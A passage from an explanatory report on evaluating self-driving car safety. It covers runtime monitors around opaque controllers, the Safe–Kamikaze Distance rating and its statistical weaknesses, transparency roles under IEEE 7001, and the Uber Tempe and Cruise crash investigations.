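Let R be the set of states from which the safe controller provably avoids a collision. The monitor leaves the opaque controller in charge only if every state the vehicle could reach before the next check, whatever the controller commands, is still in R. In the earlier braking example, a car doing 10 metres per second could stop within 10 metres. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the car can accelerate by at most 3 m/s². In the worst case, the car accelerates at full throttle until the next check, covering 1.0 metre and reaching 10.3 metres per second, and then needs another 10.6 metres to stop. The monitor therefore allows any throttle command for the next tenth of a second if the obstacle is more than 11.6 metres away, and otherwise applies the brakes.

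The car starts in R, and every check either keeps it in R or puts the safe controller in charge while it is still there. This argument never mentions how the opaque controller chooses its commands, so the controller can be a secret program or a network that nobody understands, and it can change every day. It can stay opaque on four conditions:

- Engineers have verified the monitor, the safe controller and the switch between them.
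- The model of the vehicle sets correct limits on what any command can do between two checks.
- The monitor receives accurate information about the vehicle and its surroundings.
- The opaque controller can't bypass the switch, delay the monitor or alter its data.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a variant in which the safe controller's internal design is also unknown, so the checking has to happen while the machine is running.

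The third condition is the hardest to meet on a road. If perception misses a pedestrian, a monitor that uses the same perception software will also treat the road as clear and let the car drive on. In the OpenPilot crash, a monitor using the same best estimate of the other car's position would probably have allowed the acceleration too. Giving the monitor its own sensor, such as a lidar, helps. The monitor then only has to detect something solid in the car's path, which is easier than telling pedestrians from posts, but it may brake for a drifting plastic bag and cause a rear-end collision.

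The monitor can't protect people it can't see, either. If a child runs out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead, the car leaves R instantly. To rule this out, the monitor would have to assume a child is behind every van. With the brakes in the example, the car could then pass parked vans at no more than about 25 km/h. The proof also fails if ice makes the brakes weaker than the model assumes, or if stopping is itself dangerous, as on a railway crossing. And it covers only the property the engineers chose. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors concentrate on collisions, staying on the road and whether a manoeuvre is feasible. A monitor of that kind would not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses.

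Some monitors are neural networks and come with no proof. The one that Cheng and colleagues built reads the internal messages of Baidu's Apollo software and predicts whether the car will crash within three seconds. When set to allow false alarms on 5% of safe frames, it recognised 15 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than the best rival in one scenario, and 24 points more in another. But at ten frames a second, 5% would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average, so the car couldn't brake for each one. Such a monitor may be useful for warnings, but it can't justify leaving the main controller opaque, because it sometimes misses a crash and needs access to messages that a maker might want to keep secret.

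The table compares the mixed design with the other two approaches.

| | Black-box assessment | White-box verification | Opaque controller with a verified monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim supported | The vehicle fails in certain situations, or at a certain rate under a stated traffic model | A stated property holds in every case the model allows | The vehicle stays in states from which it can avoid a collision, whatever the opaque controller commands |
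| Assumptions | Realistic traffic and simulation; unchanged software | Correct model, requirement and verification tool | Accurate sensing and vehicle model; a safe fallback; a switch that the controller can't bypass |
| Scale | Complete vehicles of any complexity, but rare failures take many runs | Small control programs, and large networks if the property is narrow | Controllers of any size, if the monitor and fallback stay simple |
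| Diagnosis | Shows when the vehicle fails, but seldom why | Often shows the input or line of code responsible | Shows when the monitor stepped in, but not why the controller went wrong |
| Secrecy | The maker can keep its code and weights private | Whoever does the verification needs the code, model or weights | The maker has to open the monitor, fallback and switch, but not the main controller |
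| Cost per update | New test runs for each version | From seconds to over 1,000 processor-hours for a network; months for a code review by experts | Little if only the opaque controller changes; a new proof if the brakes, sensors or monitor change |

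## The Safe–Kamikaze Distance, a safety rating for consumers

A proof about a braking program or a list of failed driving skills isn't much use to someone choosing between two cars. Cai Huang and Kurniawati, of the Australian National University (ANU), propose a single rating for self-driving cars, the Safe–Kamikaze Distance (SKD), modelled on NCAP's. It measures how far a pedestrian who crosses safely would have to stray before the car hit them, so a longer distance should mean a safer car.

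SKD is a safety indicator that only ranks cars. A car with an SKD of 4 may not crash half as often as a car with an SKD of 2, and an insurer couldn't use either number to predict claims. That would take a failure rate, which has a unit and can be used in calculations. At the rate Liu and colleagues estimated, for example, Autoware would crash about 30 times in 10,000 miles.

An indicator can distinguish between cars that never crash in testing. If two cars each complete 500 crossings without a collision, the zero-failure bound puts both failure rates below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. But one might have had metres to spare every time, while the other would have hit a pedestrian who took one more step to the side. Cai Huang and Kurniawati argue that this margin matters because a safe car has to leave room for errors from causes such as worn tyres, a wet road or a driver who takes over late.

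### From a safe crossing to a collision

The method has four steps:

1. Collect safe paths, on which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car without a collision. They can come from recordings of real people, from a regulator's standard test or from a computer.
2. For each safe path, have a planning program look for paths that stay as close to it as possible but end in a collision. Cai Huang and Kurniawati call these kamikaze trajectories.
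3. Measure the gap between each colliding path and its safe path.
4. Average the gaps.

If φ is a safe path, ψ is one of its colliding paths and d is the gap between them, then

SKD = (1/M) × the sum of d(φ, ψ) over all M pairs.

Suppose an assessor pairs each of two safe paths with two colliding paths, and the gaps are 1.0, 1.4, 3.0 and 3.4 metres. The SKD is then 2.2 metres. Each gap is the distance between two paths the pedestrian could take, not between the pedestrian and the car.

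The gap d is the Fréchet distance, which mathematicians often explain with a dog on a leash. A person walks along one path and a dog along the other. Each can change speed or stop, but neither can go backwards. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both get from start to finish.

For example, one pedestrian walks straight across a lane 4 metres wide. Another walks 3 metres, steps back to the 1-metre point and then crosses. Both cover the same strip of road, so a measure that compared only the nearest points would give a distance of zero. The Fréchet distance is 1 metre, because while the second pedestrian goes back from 3 metres to 1, the first stays closest by waiting at 2.

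The leash also has to connect the ends of the two paths, which causes a problem for a safety rating. A colliding path stops at the impact, perhaps in the middle of the road, while the safe path continues to the far side. If the safe path ends 2 metres from the point of impact, the Fréchet distance is at least 2 metres, even if the pedestrian followed the safe path exactly until the impact. An assessor could cut off the safe path at the corresponding point, but Cai Huang and Kurniawati don't describe this.

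Even with that correction, the distance ignores timing. Suppose a pedestrian walks along the safe path but pauses in front of the car, and the car hits them. The gap up to the impact is zero, whether the pause lasted half a second or ten seconds. A car that handles all but the longest pauses would therefore score no better than one that fails on short ones.

### How the program plans a collision

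The planning program controls a simulated pedestrian. It has the pedestrian's location but can't predict exactly how the car will react. Cai Huang and Kurniawati therefore treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The program keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the hidden part, and updates it after every observation.

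Suppose the car starts braking when the pedestrian is either 10 or 14 metres away, and the program considers the two equally likely. It then observes the car at about 12 metres, still at full speed. Because the measurements are noisy, a car that brakes at 14 metres would look like this 10% of the time, and a car that brakes at 10 metres would do so 90% of the time. The program's estimate of the probability that the car brakes at 10 metres rises from 50% to 90%, and it can now choose a path that would not have worked against a car that brakes at 14 metres.

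The program earns a large reward for a collision and pays a penalty for each bit of distance from the safe path. If a collision is worth 100 points and each metre costs 10, a 1-metre detour with a 90% chance of a collision has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80. A 3-metre detour that is certain to cause one is worth 70, so the program prefers the shorter detour. Over a whole crossing, the value of a belief b is

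V(b) = the maximum over actions a of [R(b, a) + γ × the sum over observations o of P(o | b, a) × V(b′)],

where R is the immediate reward, b′ is the updated belief after seeing o, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program therefore also prefers to collide soon.

Solving this equation exactly would take too long, so the planning software simulates many possible futures and picks the best action it finds. A weak planner may miss the nearest colliding path and settle for one farther away, which raises the SKD and makes the car look safer than it is.

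### Nine braking rules and one learned controller

Cai Huang and Kurniawati first tested SKD on nine simple controllers. Each drove a car along a single lane at 30 km/h and braked at about 3.5 m/s² once the pedestrian was within a set distance. At that rate the car needs 9.9 metres to stop. The most aggressive controller started braking at about 5 metres, half the stopping distance, and the most cautious at 11.4 metres, 1.15 times the stopping distance. The pedestrian moved at 2.5 metres per second, a jogging pace.

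The researchers used two sets of five safe paths, one taken from recordings of real pedestrians and one generated by a planner that tried to cross quickly without a collision. For each controller, they generated 100 colliding paths per safe path, or 500 pairs per set. With both sets, SKD was higher for more cautious controllers. They also ran simulations in which the pedestrian followed the safe paths, and the more cautious controllers had fewer collisions.

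SKD was almost certain to pass this test because the nine controllers differ in only one setting. When a car brakes earlier, the pedestrian almost always has to go farther out of their way to be hit. Real driving systems differ in many ways at once, and one might brake early for pedestrians ahead but react badly to those who turn back.

Tests of the most aggressive controller also revealed a flaw. The controller hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs on the recorded "safe" paths and 80% on the generated ones. Both sets of paths should have been close to a collision and had similar SKDs, but their SKDs differed by more than 0.5. Cai Huang and Kurniawati attribute this to random variation in the car's braking, which they had left out of the planner's model.

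They then tested a machine-learning controller in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The controller's SKD was 2.31 ± 0.08 with the generated paths and 5.70 ± 0.18 with the recorded ones, and it had no collisions in either case. The researchers don't give a unit for SKD, but they use metres in their speeds and distances.

Each run took less than 11 seconds, so 500 runs take about 23 minutes on a quad-core desktop, which is fast enough to repeat after every software update. However, those runs cover only one situation. At the same pace, a rating based on 14 situations, the number the Michigan researchers chose for their competency test, would take over five hours.

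### What the theorem guarantees

Cai Huang and Kurniawati support SKD with a theorem. Let D be the gap for a randomly drawn pair of paths, δ its average (the SKD) and Var(D) its variance, which measures how much the gaps differ from one another. For any small distance η below δ,

P(D ≤ η) ≤ (Var(D) + 2ηδ) / (Var(D) + δ²).

The proof starts from the general fact that a nonnegative quantity D exceeds a fraction θ of its mean δ with probability at least (1 − θ)²δ² / (Var(D) + δ²). Setting θ = η/δ and subtracting this bound from 1 gives an upper limit on the probability of a gap of at most η. Dropping the small −η² term from the numerator gives the theorem.

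The published results for the machine-learning controller contain enough information to work out this limit. If the 500 pairs are independent, a 95% interval of ±0.18 means a standard error of 0.18/1.96 = 0.092. The variance is 500 × 0.092², or about 4.2. For a gap of half a metre, the limit is then

(4.2 + 2 × 0.5 × 5.70) / (4.2 + 5.70²) = 9.9/36.7 = 27%.

The table gives the results for both sets of safe paths.

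| Safe paths | SKD (δ) | Var(D) | Limit on P(D ≤ 0.5) | Limit on P(D ≤ 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 5.70 | 4.2 | 27% | 11% |
| Generated | 2.31 | 0.83 | 51% | 14% |

For the generated paths, the theorem shows only that at most about half of the colliding paths lie within half a metre of a safe one. The true share could be zero. The last column shows that the theorem can't rule out a gap of zero in 14% of pairs. Cantelli's inequality, another standard result using only the average and variance, lowers the half-metre limits from 27% and 51% to about 13% and 20%. Counting the small gaps among the 500 pairs would be simpler and more informative than either formula.

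Even a tighter limit wouldn't limit the danger to pedestrians. Strictly, P(D ≤ η) is the probability that the planner's colliding path lies within η of the safe path, although Cai Huang and Kurniawati describe it as the probability that a small deformation turns a safe path into a colliding one. A real pedestrian might almost never take that colliding path, and the planner might have missed an even closer one. The inequality would apply equally well to rainfall or incomes, so its link to safety depends entirely on how well the planner and the safe paths represent real crossings.

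### Why more samples don't help

The theorem needs both δ and Var(D), but Cai Huang and Kurniawati propose publishing only δ. One of their reasons is that generating more paths can make Var(D) as small as necessary. This is mistaken, because more samples reduce the error of the average, not the variance of D. Measuring a million adults instead of a hundred gives a more precise average height, but the adults' heights vary as much as before. With 50,000 pairs instead of 500, the interval around 5.70 would shrink from ±0.18 to about ±0.02, but Var(D) would still be about 4.2 and the limit would still be 27%.

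Their other reason is that a variance is harder to estimate than an average. This is true, but the assessor has to estimate the variance anyway to calculate the SKD's margin of error.

Leaving out the variance can make a dangerous car look safe. Suppose every gap for car A is 3 metres, while half of the gaps for car B are 0.2 metres and half are 5.8 metres. Both cars have an SKD of 3, but in half of the cases a pedestrian in front of car B is 0.2 metres from a path that ends in a collision. The theorem would reflect some of this difference, with a half-metre limit of 33% for car A and 64% for car B, but a buyer who saw only the SKD would think the cars were equally safe.

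The margins of error are probably also too small, because each set of 100 colliding paths shares one safe path, so the pairs are unlikely to be independent. In the worst case, all the variation comes from the five safe paths, and the 500 pairs count as only five independent results. The interval around 5.70 would then be about ±2.5.

### One controller with two scores

The machine-learning controller's two scores, 2.31 and 5.70, are a bigger problem for a consumer rating than the loose theorem. The same software had no collisions in either test, yet one score is almost two and a half times the other.

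Some difference is reasonable, since a pedestrian who crosses well ahead of the car has more room for error than one who crosses just in front of it. For most of the nine simple controllers, the recorded paths likewise had a higher SKD and a lower collision rate. But this means SKD measures the crossing as well as the car. The length of the safe paths may also affect SKD, because of how the Fréchet distance treats their ends.

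For the recorded paths, the researchers also made the car smaller to match the one in the recordings, then adjusted its dynamics so that collisions were still possible. The two scores therefore don't show how much of the difference is due to the paths alone.

A test service could solve much of this problem by using the same safe paths for every car. It would still have to justify its choice of paths, because one set might favour cars that brake early and another cars that steer well. SKD has no traffic model on which to base that choice. It gives a 2-metre detour the same weight whether the pedestrian is avoiding a puddle or running straight at the car. Suppose one car is vulnerable only to people who run at it, with a gap of 2 metres, and another only to people who step around puddles, with a gap of 3 metres. The second car gets the better score, although it would probably hit more people.

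### How black-box the method is

SKD requires no access to the car's code, but the planner needs a predictive model of the car. For the machine-learning controller, Cai Huang and Kurniawati fitted this model to data from simulated drives, so that test was black-box. For the nine simple controllers, they gave the planner the exact multiplier that determined when the car would brake, so those tests were grey-box. The best evidence that SKD rises with caution comes from the grey-box tests.

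An inaccurate model can distort the rating. Cai Huang and Kurniawati expect an erratic car to get a lower SKD, because its errors sometimes bring a collision closer and the method looks for the closest ones. But the planner can exploit those errors only if its model includes them, which is why the most aggressive controller's scores went wrong. A car that is merely hard to predict might get a better score than it deserves. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Automatic Testing Mechanism (ATM)*, a project page from the University of York, describes a preliminary trial with one safe path and 100 colliding ones. Safer cars had relatively high scores, but the results varied, and the team suspected the simulated pedestrian's uncertain understanding of the car was the cause.

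The definition of SKD also excludes failed attempts. If the planner hits a car in only 10 of 100 attempts, the average includes just those 10 paths. The other 90 attempts don't improve the car's score, and a car that the planner could never hit would have no score.

### The 2024 extension

In 2024, Ang and Kurniawati published the one direct extension, *A POMDP Approach for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars*. They kept the average Fréchet distance but replaced the planner, and they tested four learned driving systems. They dropped the theorem and presented the distance only as a way to rank cars.

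The new planner, called Constraint-Aware Tree (CAT), considers several limits on how far the pedestrian may stray, such as 1, 2 and 3 metres, instead of using a fixed penalty to trade collisions against distance. At each step, it follows the tightest limit that still offers a good chance of a collision. CAT can use one simulated future to evaluate several limits at once, since a pedestrian who breaks the 3-metre limit has also broken the other two.

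Ang and Kurniawati tested the four systems in CARLA on a pedestrian crossing and on a merge between two other vehicles, each on wet and dry roads. They computed each score from 10 safe paths, with 50 colliding paths for each. To check the scores, they measured each system's collision rate over 5,000 runs per scenario, using other, randomly chosen safe paths. The systems with lower collision rates had higher scores in every scenario. A random ranking of four systems would match the collision rates about once in 24 attempts, so this agreement is unlikely to be luck.

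One system, NEAT, unexpectedly scored better at the pedestrian crossing on a wet road than on a dry one. Its collision rate confirmed this, and it drove more slowly and braked earlier in the wet.

This is much better evidence than the nine braking rules provided. Ang and Kurniawati could check the ranking because these systems collided often enough to measure. But nobody has shown that the distance correctly ranks cars that hardly ever crash. A rating would be most useful for those cars, since an assessor could just publish the collision rate for cars that crash often.

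The ranking also didn't always match results from CARLA's public leaderboard, which tests driving systems on longer routes. The lane-merging scores put the four systems in the same order as their collisions with vehicles on the leaderboard, but the pedestrian scores didn't match their collisions with pedestrians. Ang and Kurniawati suggest that other traffic on the leaderboard's routes slows cars down and gives them more time to brake. They also note that they didn't test pedestrians who step out from behind an obstacle or appear just after a turn.

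In a separate experiment, the distance depended strongly on the planner. Ang and Kurniawati ran several planners on the same 327 scenes of recorded traffic. The average distance was 9.9 with STRIVE, an older machine-learning method, and about 7.2 with CAT. With ABT, a general-purpose POMDP planner, it ranged from 8.0 to 4.2, depending on the penalty for leaving the safe path. Each planner found collisions in a different number of scenes, from 142 for STRIVE to 211 for CAT with more planning time, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. Still, two test services that chose different planners, or different settings for the same one, could give the same car very different scores.

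Ang and Kurniawati also limit the ranking to cars with similar hardware and different software. This suits a developer or an authority comparing two software releases for the same car, but it seriously restricts a consumer rating, because most buyers choose between cars with different brakes, sensors and sizes.

Work on the idea has continued. Higher Education Whisperer's *Testing the Saftey of Smart Cars* (2025) reports that Ang presented research at ANU in December 2025 on assessing robots with planned adversaries. But Kurniawati co-wrote both papers, and no independent group appears to have validated SKD or compared it with real cars' crash records.

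### Other single-number ratings

The test industry has also looked for a rating that consumers would understand. *ALKS Project* (Leggett) describes a framework that Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, developed to rate automated lane-keeping and similar systems. Virtual testing is an important part of the framework.

*NeuroNCAP* (2024) adapts the five-star scale to simulated tests built from recordings of real drives. A car earns five stars in a scenario if it avoids the collision. If it doesn't, the score falls steadily from four stars to zero as the impact speed rises towards a reference speed, so an impact at half the reference speed earns two stars. SKD ignores impact speed, so a gentle bump counts the same as a fatal collision. But NeuroNCAP gives five stars to a car that stops 10 centimetres short as well as one that stops 10 metres short, a difference SKD is meant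 to measure.

The driving score on CARLA's leaderboard combines safety with progress. In the version that *Safety2Drive* (2025) uses, it is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by

1 / (1 + the sum of the penalties for all infractions).

The penalty is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.4 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian therefore scores 100 × 1/2 = 50, while a car that stops safely after 40% of the route and commits no infractions scores 40. Developers may want to know which system gets farther, but a buyer who treated the score as a safety rating would choose the car that hit the pedestrian.

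Some ratings need information from inside the car. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) produces a score from 0 to 1 and sorts it into five classes, the lowest of which is "insufficient, high risk of fatality". The score covers only perception.

*DaVoS* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each moment of a drive. The score is based on the car's slack, which is the distance to the first conflict it predicts on its planned path minus the distance it will travel before a new decision can take effect. A car moving at 20 metres per second with a delay of 0.6 seconds travels 12 metres before it can respond. If it predicts a conflict 112 metres ahead, it has 100 metres of slack, which gives a score of 73 on the scale in the paper's highway example. He and colleagues intend the score for comparing systems under matched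 conditions, not as a safety certificate.

Unlike SKD, this score shows whether a car's weakness is its speed, its delay or its planning. But it relies on the car's own plan and predictions, so an outside assessor needs the maker's cooperation. Like a monitor that shares the car's perception software, the score gives no warning of a pedestrian the car hasn't detected.

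## Who can leave which parts opaque

The Australian team that proposed the Safe–Kamikaze Distance (SKD) also considered how a public rating service might use it. In guidance for the University of York's Assuring Autonomy programme, they divide the work among six roles and specify how much of the assessment the people in each role have to understand.

### Six roles around one rating

- Consumers need to know only what the rating means, so that they can compare models. The calculation can stay hidden, as it does for car buyers who use NCAP ratings. They need no training.
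- Testers run the assessment software with fixed settings. They don't have to know how it generates the pedestrian's paths, but they have to check that it has generated enough of them. They also have to be able to copy a vehicle's software or run the tests on the vehicle itself. The team suggests a technical high school education plus a year of intensive training.
- Testing engineers maintain the software and adjust it for new regulations or new kinds of robot. They may change only the settings that a certification authority has approved, and they need to know how each change affects the rating. The details of every component can stay hidden. The team expects the equivalent of a three-year diploma.
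- Certification authorities check the assessment software, so they need a testing engineer's knowledge and an understanding of how the code implements the methods. The team expects the equivalent of an undergraduate degree.
- Standardisation authorities decide which ways of generating paths are acceptable and how much statistical confidence a rating needs. They need a testing engineer's knowledge and a deeper grasp of statistics, again at degree level.
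- Developers, whether of the vehicles or of the assessment software, have to understand the whole method. The team expects the same education that robotics engineers and researchers have today.

Testers work out how many colliding paths they need from the variance of a first batch. For the machine-learning controller with an SKD of 5.70, the variance was about 4.2, so a margin of error of ±0.1 would take 1.96² × 4.2/0.1², or about 1,600 paths. This formula is valid only if the paths are independent. The 500 colliding paths share only five safe ones, so they aren't independent, and testers who don't know this will report far too small a margin. Testers therefore need to know about this sharing in the planner's output, though they don't need its code.

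A developer who understands the whole test can tune a car to pass it, which is why the team criticises fixed test scenarios. Its method generates new colliding paths for each vehicle, so a developer can know the method without knowing the paths in advance.

### The car-wash model

The team wants owners to have their vehicles retested at least after every major update. They compare the service to a car wash, in that the owner would leave the vehicle for 15 to 30 minutes and come back to a result. Owners might instead upload a copy of the software. Those with a tester's training could use a home kit, although the team wants strict certification of home results for robots that work mostly among people.

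Half an hour is realistic only for simulation, and a rating that covered 14 situations would need about 14 desktop computers to finish in that time. Track tests would take far longer.

Not every owner may need to bring their vehicle in for testing. If 100,000 cars run identical software, one test of that release covers the software in all of them, and each car needs only a check that it is running that release. Individual tests make more sense for robots that keep learning from their own data. Brake wear and dirt on sensors also differ from car to car, and testing a copy of the software doesn't cover them.

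The scheme has two certifications. The first covers the result and confirms that the service used appropriate settings. An addition to the assessment software can do this automatically, so owners don't have to wait for an official after each update. The second, which the team suggests doing about once a year, confirms that nobody has altered the assessment software, including the automatic certifier. The team says the whole scheme is still in its infancy and needs extensive review before anyone deploys it.

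This guidance is mainly about the opacity of the assessment. It includes little about who should be able to look inside the vehicle, beyond requiring that a tester can copy or run its software. York's later system-level guidance, SACE, concentrates on the vehicle. The University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* describes SACE as a method for developers to produce evidence and combine it into a safety case.

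### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE, an international engineering association, has a standard for how much an autonomous system should reveal to different people. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped write the draft, describe it in *IEEE P7001*. The draft covers five groups: users; bystanders and the wider public; safety certifiers; accident investigators; and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own transparency scale, where 0 means none. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the published version, IEEE 7001-2021, has five levels for each group.

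For accident investigators, the draft's levels for robots build on one another:

1. The robot records the situation around it before and during an accident, for later playback.
2. It also keeps a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, users' commands and the signals sent to its motors or brakes.
3. The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions, such as a decision to pull over.
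4. The log includes the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers supply tools for viewing the log.

Users need much less. Level 1 is a manual that describes how the robot will behave, and level 2 is an interactive version. At levels 3 and 4, the robot can explain what it just did or what it would do in a given situation. Winfield and colleagues caution that explanations can make people trust a system too much. For certifiers, the lowest level is documentation of how the maker verified and validated the system, while higher levels may require source code and details of the training data.

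A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A delivery robot with a good manual and no recorder would comply, although nobody could investigate its accidents properly. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a claim of compliance misleading unless the maker states the level for each group. They would choose the levels according to risk. For an imaginary hospital cleaning robot, they consider level 3 enough for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. A driverless car has far more behaviours and can kill someone, so by the same reasoning its investigators need at least level 4.

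### People the six roles leave out

Companies often build suppliers' closed components into their vehicles. Uber, for example, ran road tests in Arizona with Volvo SUVs that came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber added its own driving system and a lidar whose data first went through a processing unit made by the lidar's manufacturer.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, examined this arrangement after a fatal crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Volvo's safety systems switched off whenever Uber's system took over. The companies gave two reasons. Both sets of radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which system to obey if both tried to brake. The NTSB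 concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber found a way to keep Volvo's systems available.

Uber did not need to see the code in Volvo's component, but it had to know how the component behaved at its boundaries. A company in this position needs to know what the component is guaranteed to do, when it switches off or fails, and whether an update changes any of this.

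Fleet operators can leave the code closed too, but they need to know the operating domain in detail because the software may not enforce all of it. Uber's system could be engaged only on its mapped routes, but the person in the driver's seat was responsible for avoiding heavy rain and snow.

Insurers can price a policy from miles driven and claims filed, without looking inside the vehicle. If the parties dispute who caused a crash, the insurer also needs the vehicle's records. Winfield and colleagues include insurance settlements among the needs of lawyers and expert witnesses.

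Courts can't always benefit from the access that official investigators had. US law bars any part of an NTSB accident report from evidence in a civil suit for damages over that accident. The IEEE draft's levels for lawyers mostly concern the company's processes, such as certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment and audit trails. These may show whether a company was careful, but not what its car did. In the Toyota throttle case, access to the code allowed an expert witness to find the serious weaknesses.

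Bystanders need the least technical information, although they never chose to share the road with the vehicle. The IEEE draft's first level requires a robot to be recognisable as an autonomous machine, and higher levels cover the data it collects about people nearby. A bystander injured by the vehicle needs much more, usually through a lawyer or an investigator.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's Volvos hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's system was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive records, which show how the software classified the pedestrian.

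| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
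| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it had no basis for predicting that she would keep crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When it finally identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. By then the car couldn't avoid the crash within its braking limits, so the software sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

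NTSB investigators who visited the crash site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the dashcam recording. The recording makes the crash look hard to avoid because the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact.

The log shows that the car had begun to slow for a right turn on its planned route, and its speed fell from about 45 to 39 mph in the last two and a half seconds. Even an exact record of the car's speed would have been misleading by itself, because the slowing looks like a late attempt to brake for the pedestrian.

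Outside observation would also have missed much of how people contributed to the crash. A camera facing the operator showed that she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

A black-box test could probably have revealed the danger beforehand if someone had pushed a dummy and a bicycle across the car's path where there was no crosswalk. Ordinary road testing hadn't revealed it, even though Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The staged test still wouldn't have shown engineers whether to fix the classification, the discarded tracking history or the one-second delay.

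The NTSB could check Uber's record of the car's movements around the time of the crash against data stored in the Volvo's own control modules, and the two matched. The modules were closed, but they came from another company, so they provided a check on the developer. They couldn't confirm how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian, so the NTSB depended on Uber for that.

Both companies also made claims about what other software would have done. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. In a simulation that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its safety system, which had been switched off, would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. An outsider couldn't check either claim from the crash records alone and would need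 to run the software.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise's car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had wrongly registered a side collision, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map made the software treat that as an unacceptable place to stop.

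A bystander could have seen the most important fact, that the car moved off again with someone underneath. A contractor working for Cruise saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, and photographed the trail. The regulators weren't there, so they depended on what Cruise chose to show them.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging. Cruise's staff decided to show officials the full video in meetings without describing the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Police had already received a 14-second video that ended before the dragging.

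In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reports that the part of the video showing the dragging didn't play for NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, and that Cruise left the dragging out of its spoken summary and its first two written reports. Cruise did give NHTSA the full video the same day. It later admitted providing a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, but its lawyers interviewed only people from Cruise's side.

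The car had filmed the dragging, so better recording equipment would not have solved this problem. Regulators needed the original recording and someone to point out what it contained. They can also get evidence that doesn't pass through the company. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) cites social media posts, along with crash reports, as the reason for the agency's investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

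Outside observation could have exposed another weakness. Combining the two reports' timelines, Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing the robotaxi's lane, before the other driver hit her. The software had predicted that she would be out of the way in time. A tester could measure this behaviour with a dummy, but only internal records show that one of the car's cameras had her legs in view throughout the dragging, while the software neither classified nor tracked them.

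Internal records can also mislead. According to Quinn Emanuel's explanation, quoted in The Autopian, the car stopped after 20 feet, though its program allowed up to 100, because a diagnostic indicated a failed wheel-speed sensor. The sensor had not failed; a wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg. Someone who read only the diagnostic entry might have replaced the sensor and investigated no further.

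According to Fortune (2024), the internal investigation also couldn't establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff had seen. Notes from earlier interviews suggest that one of them saw the pedestrian on the car's hood and another saw the car already pulling over. Neither spoke to the investigating firm, Quinn Emanuel, which learned of them only after Cruise had laid off many of its workers. An investigator therefore needs recordings of what remote staff saw and heard, as well as the car's log.

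A report that a company commissions also has limits. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Exponent examined the crash frame by frame with Cruise's own viewing software, the kind of tool the IEEE draft requires at level 5. The public received a version with many pages blacked out. A vehicle that is very transparent to the investigators its maker hires can thus remain largely opaque to everyone else.

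### Checks on the hidden parts

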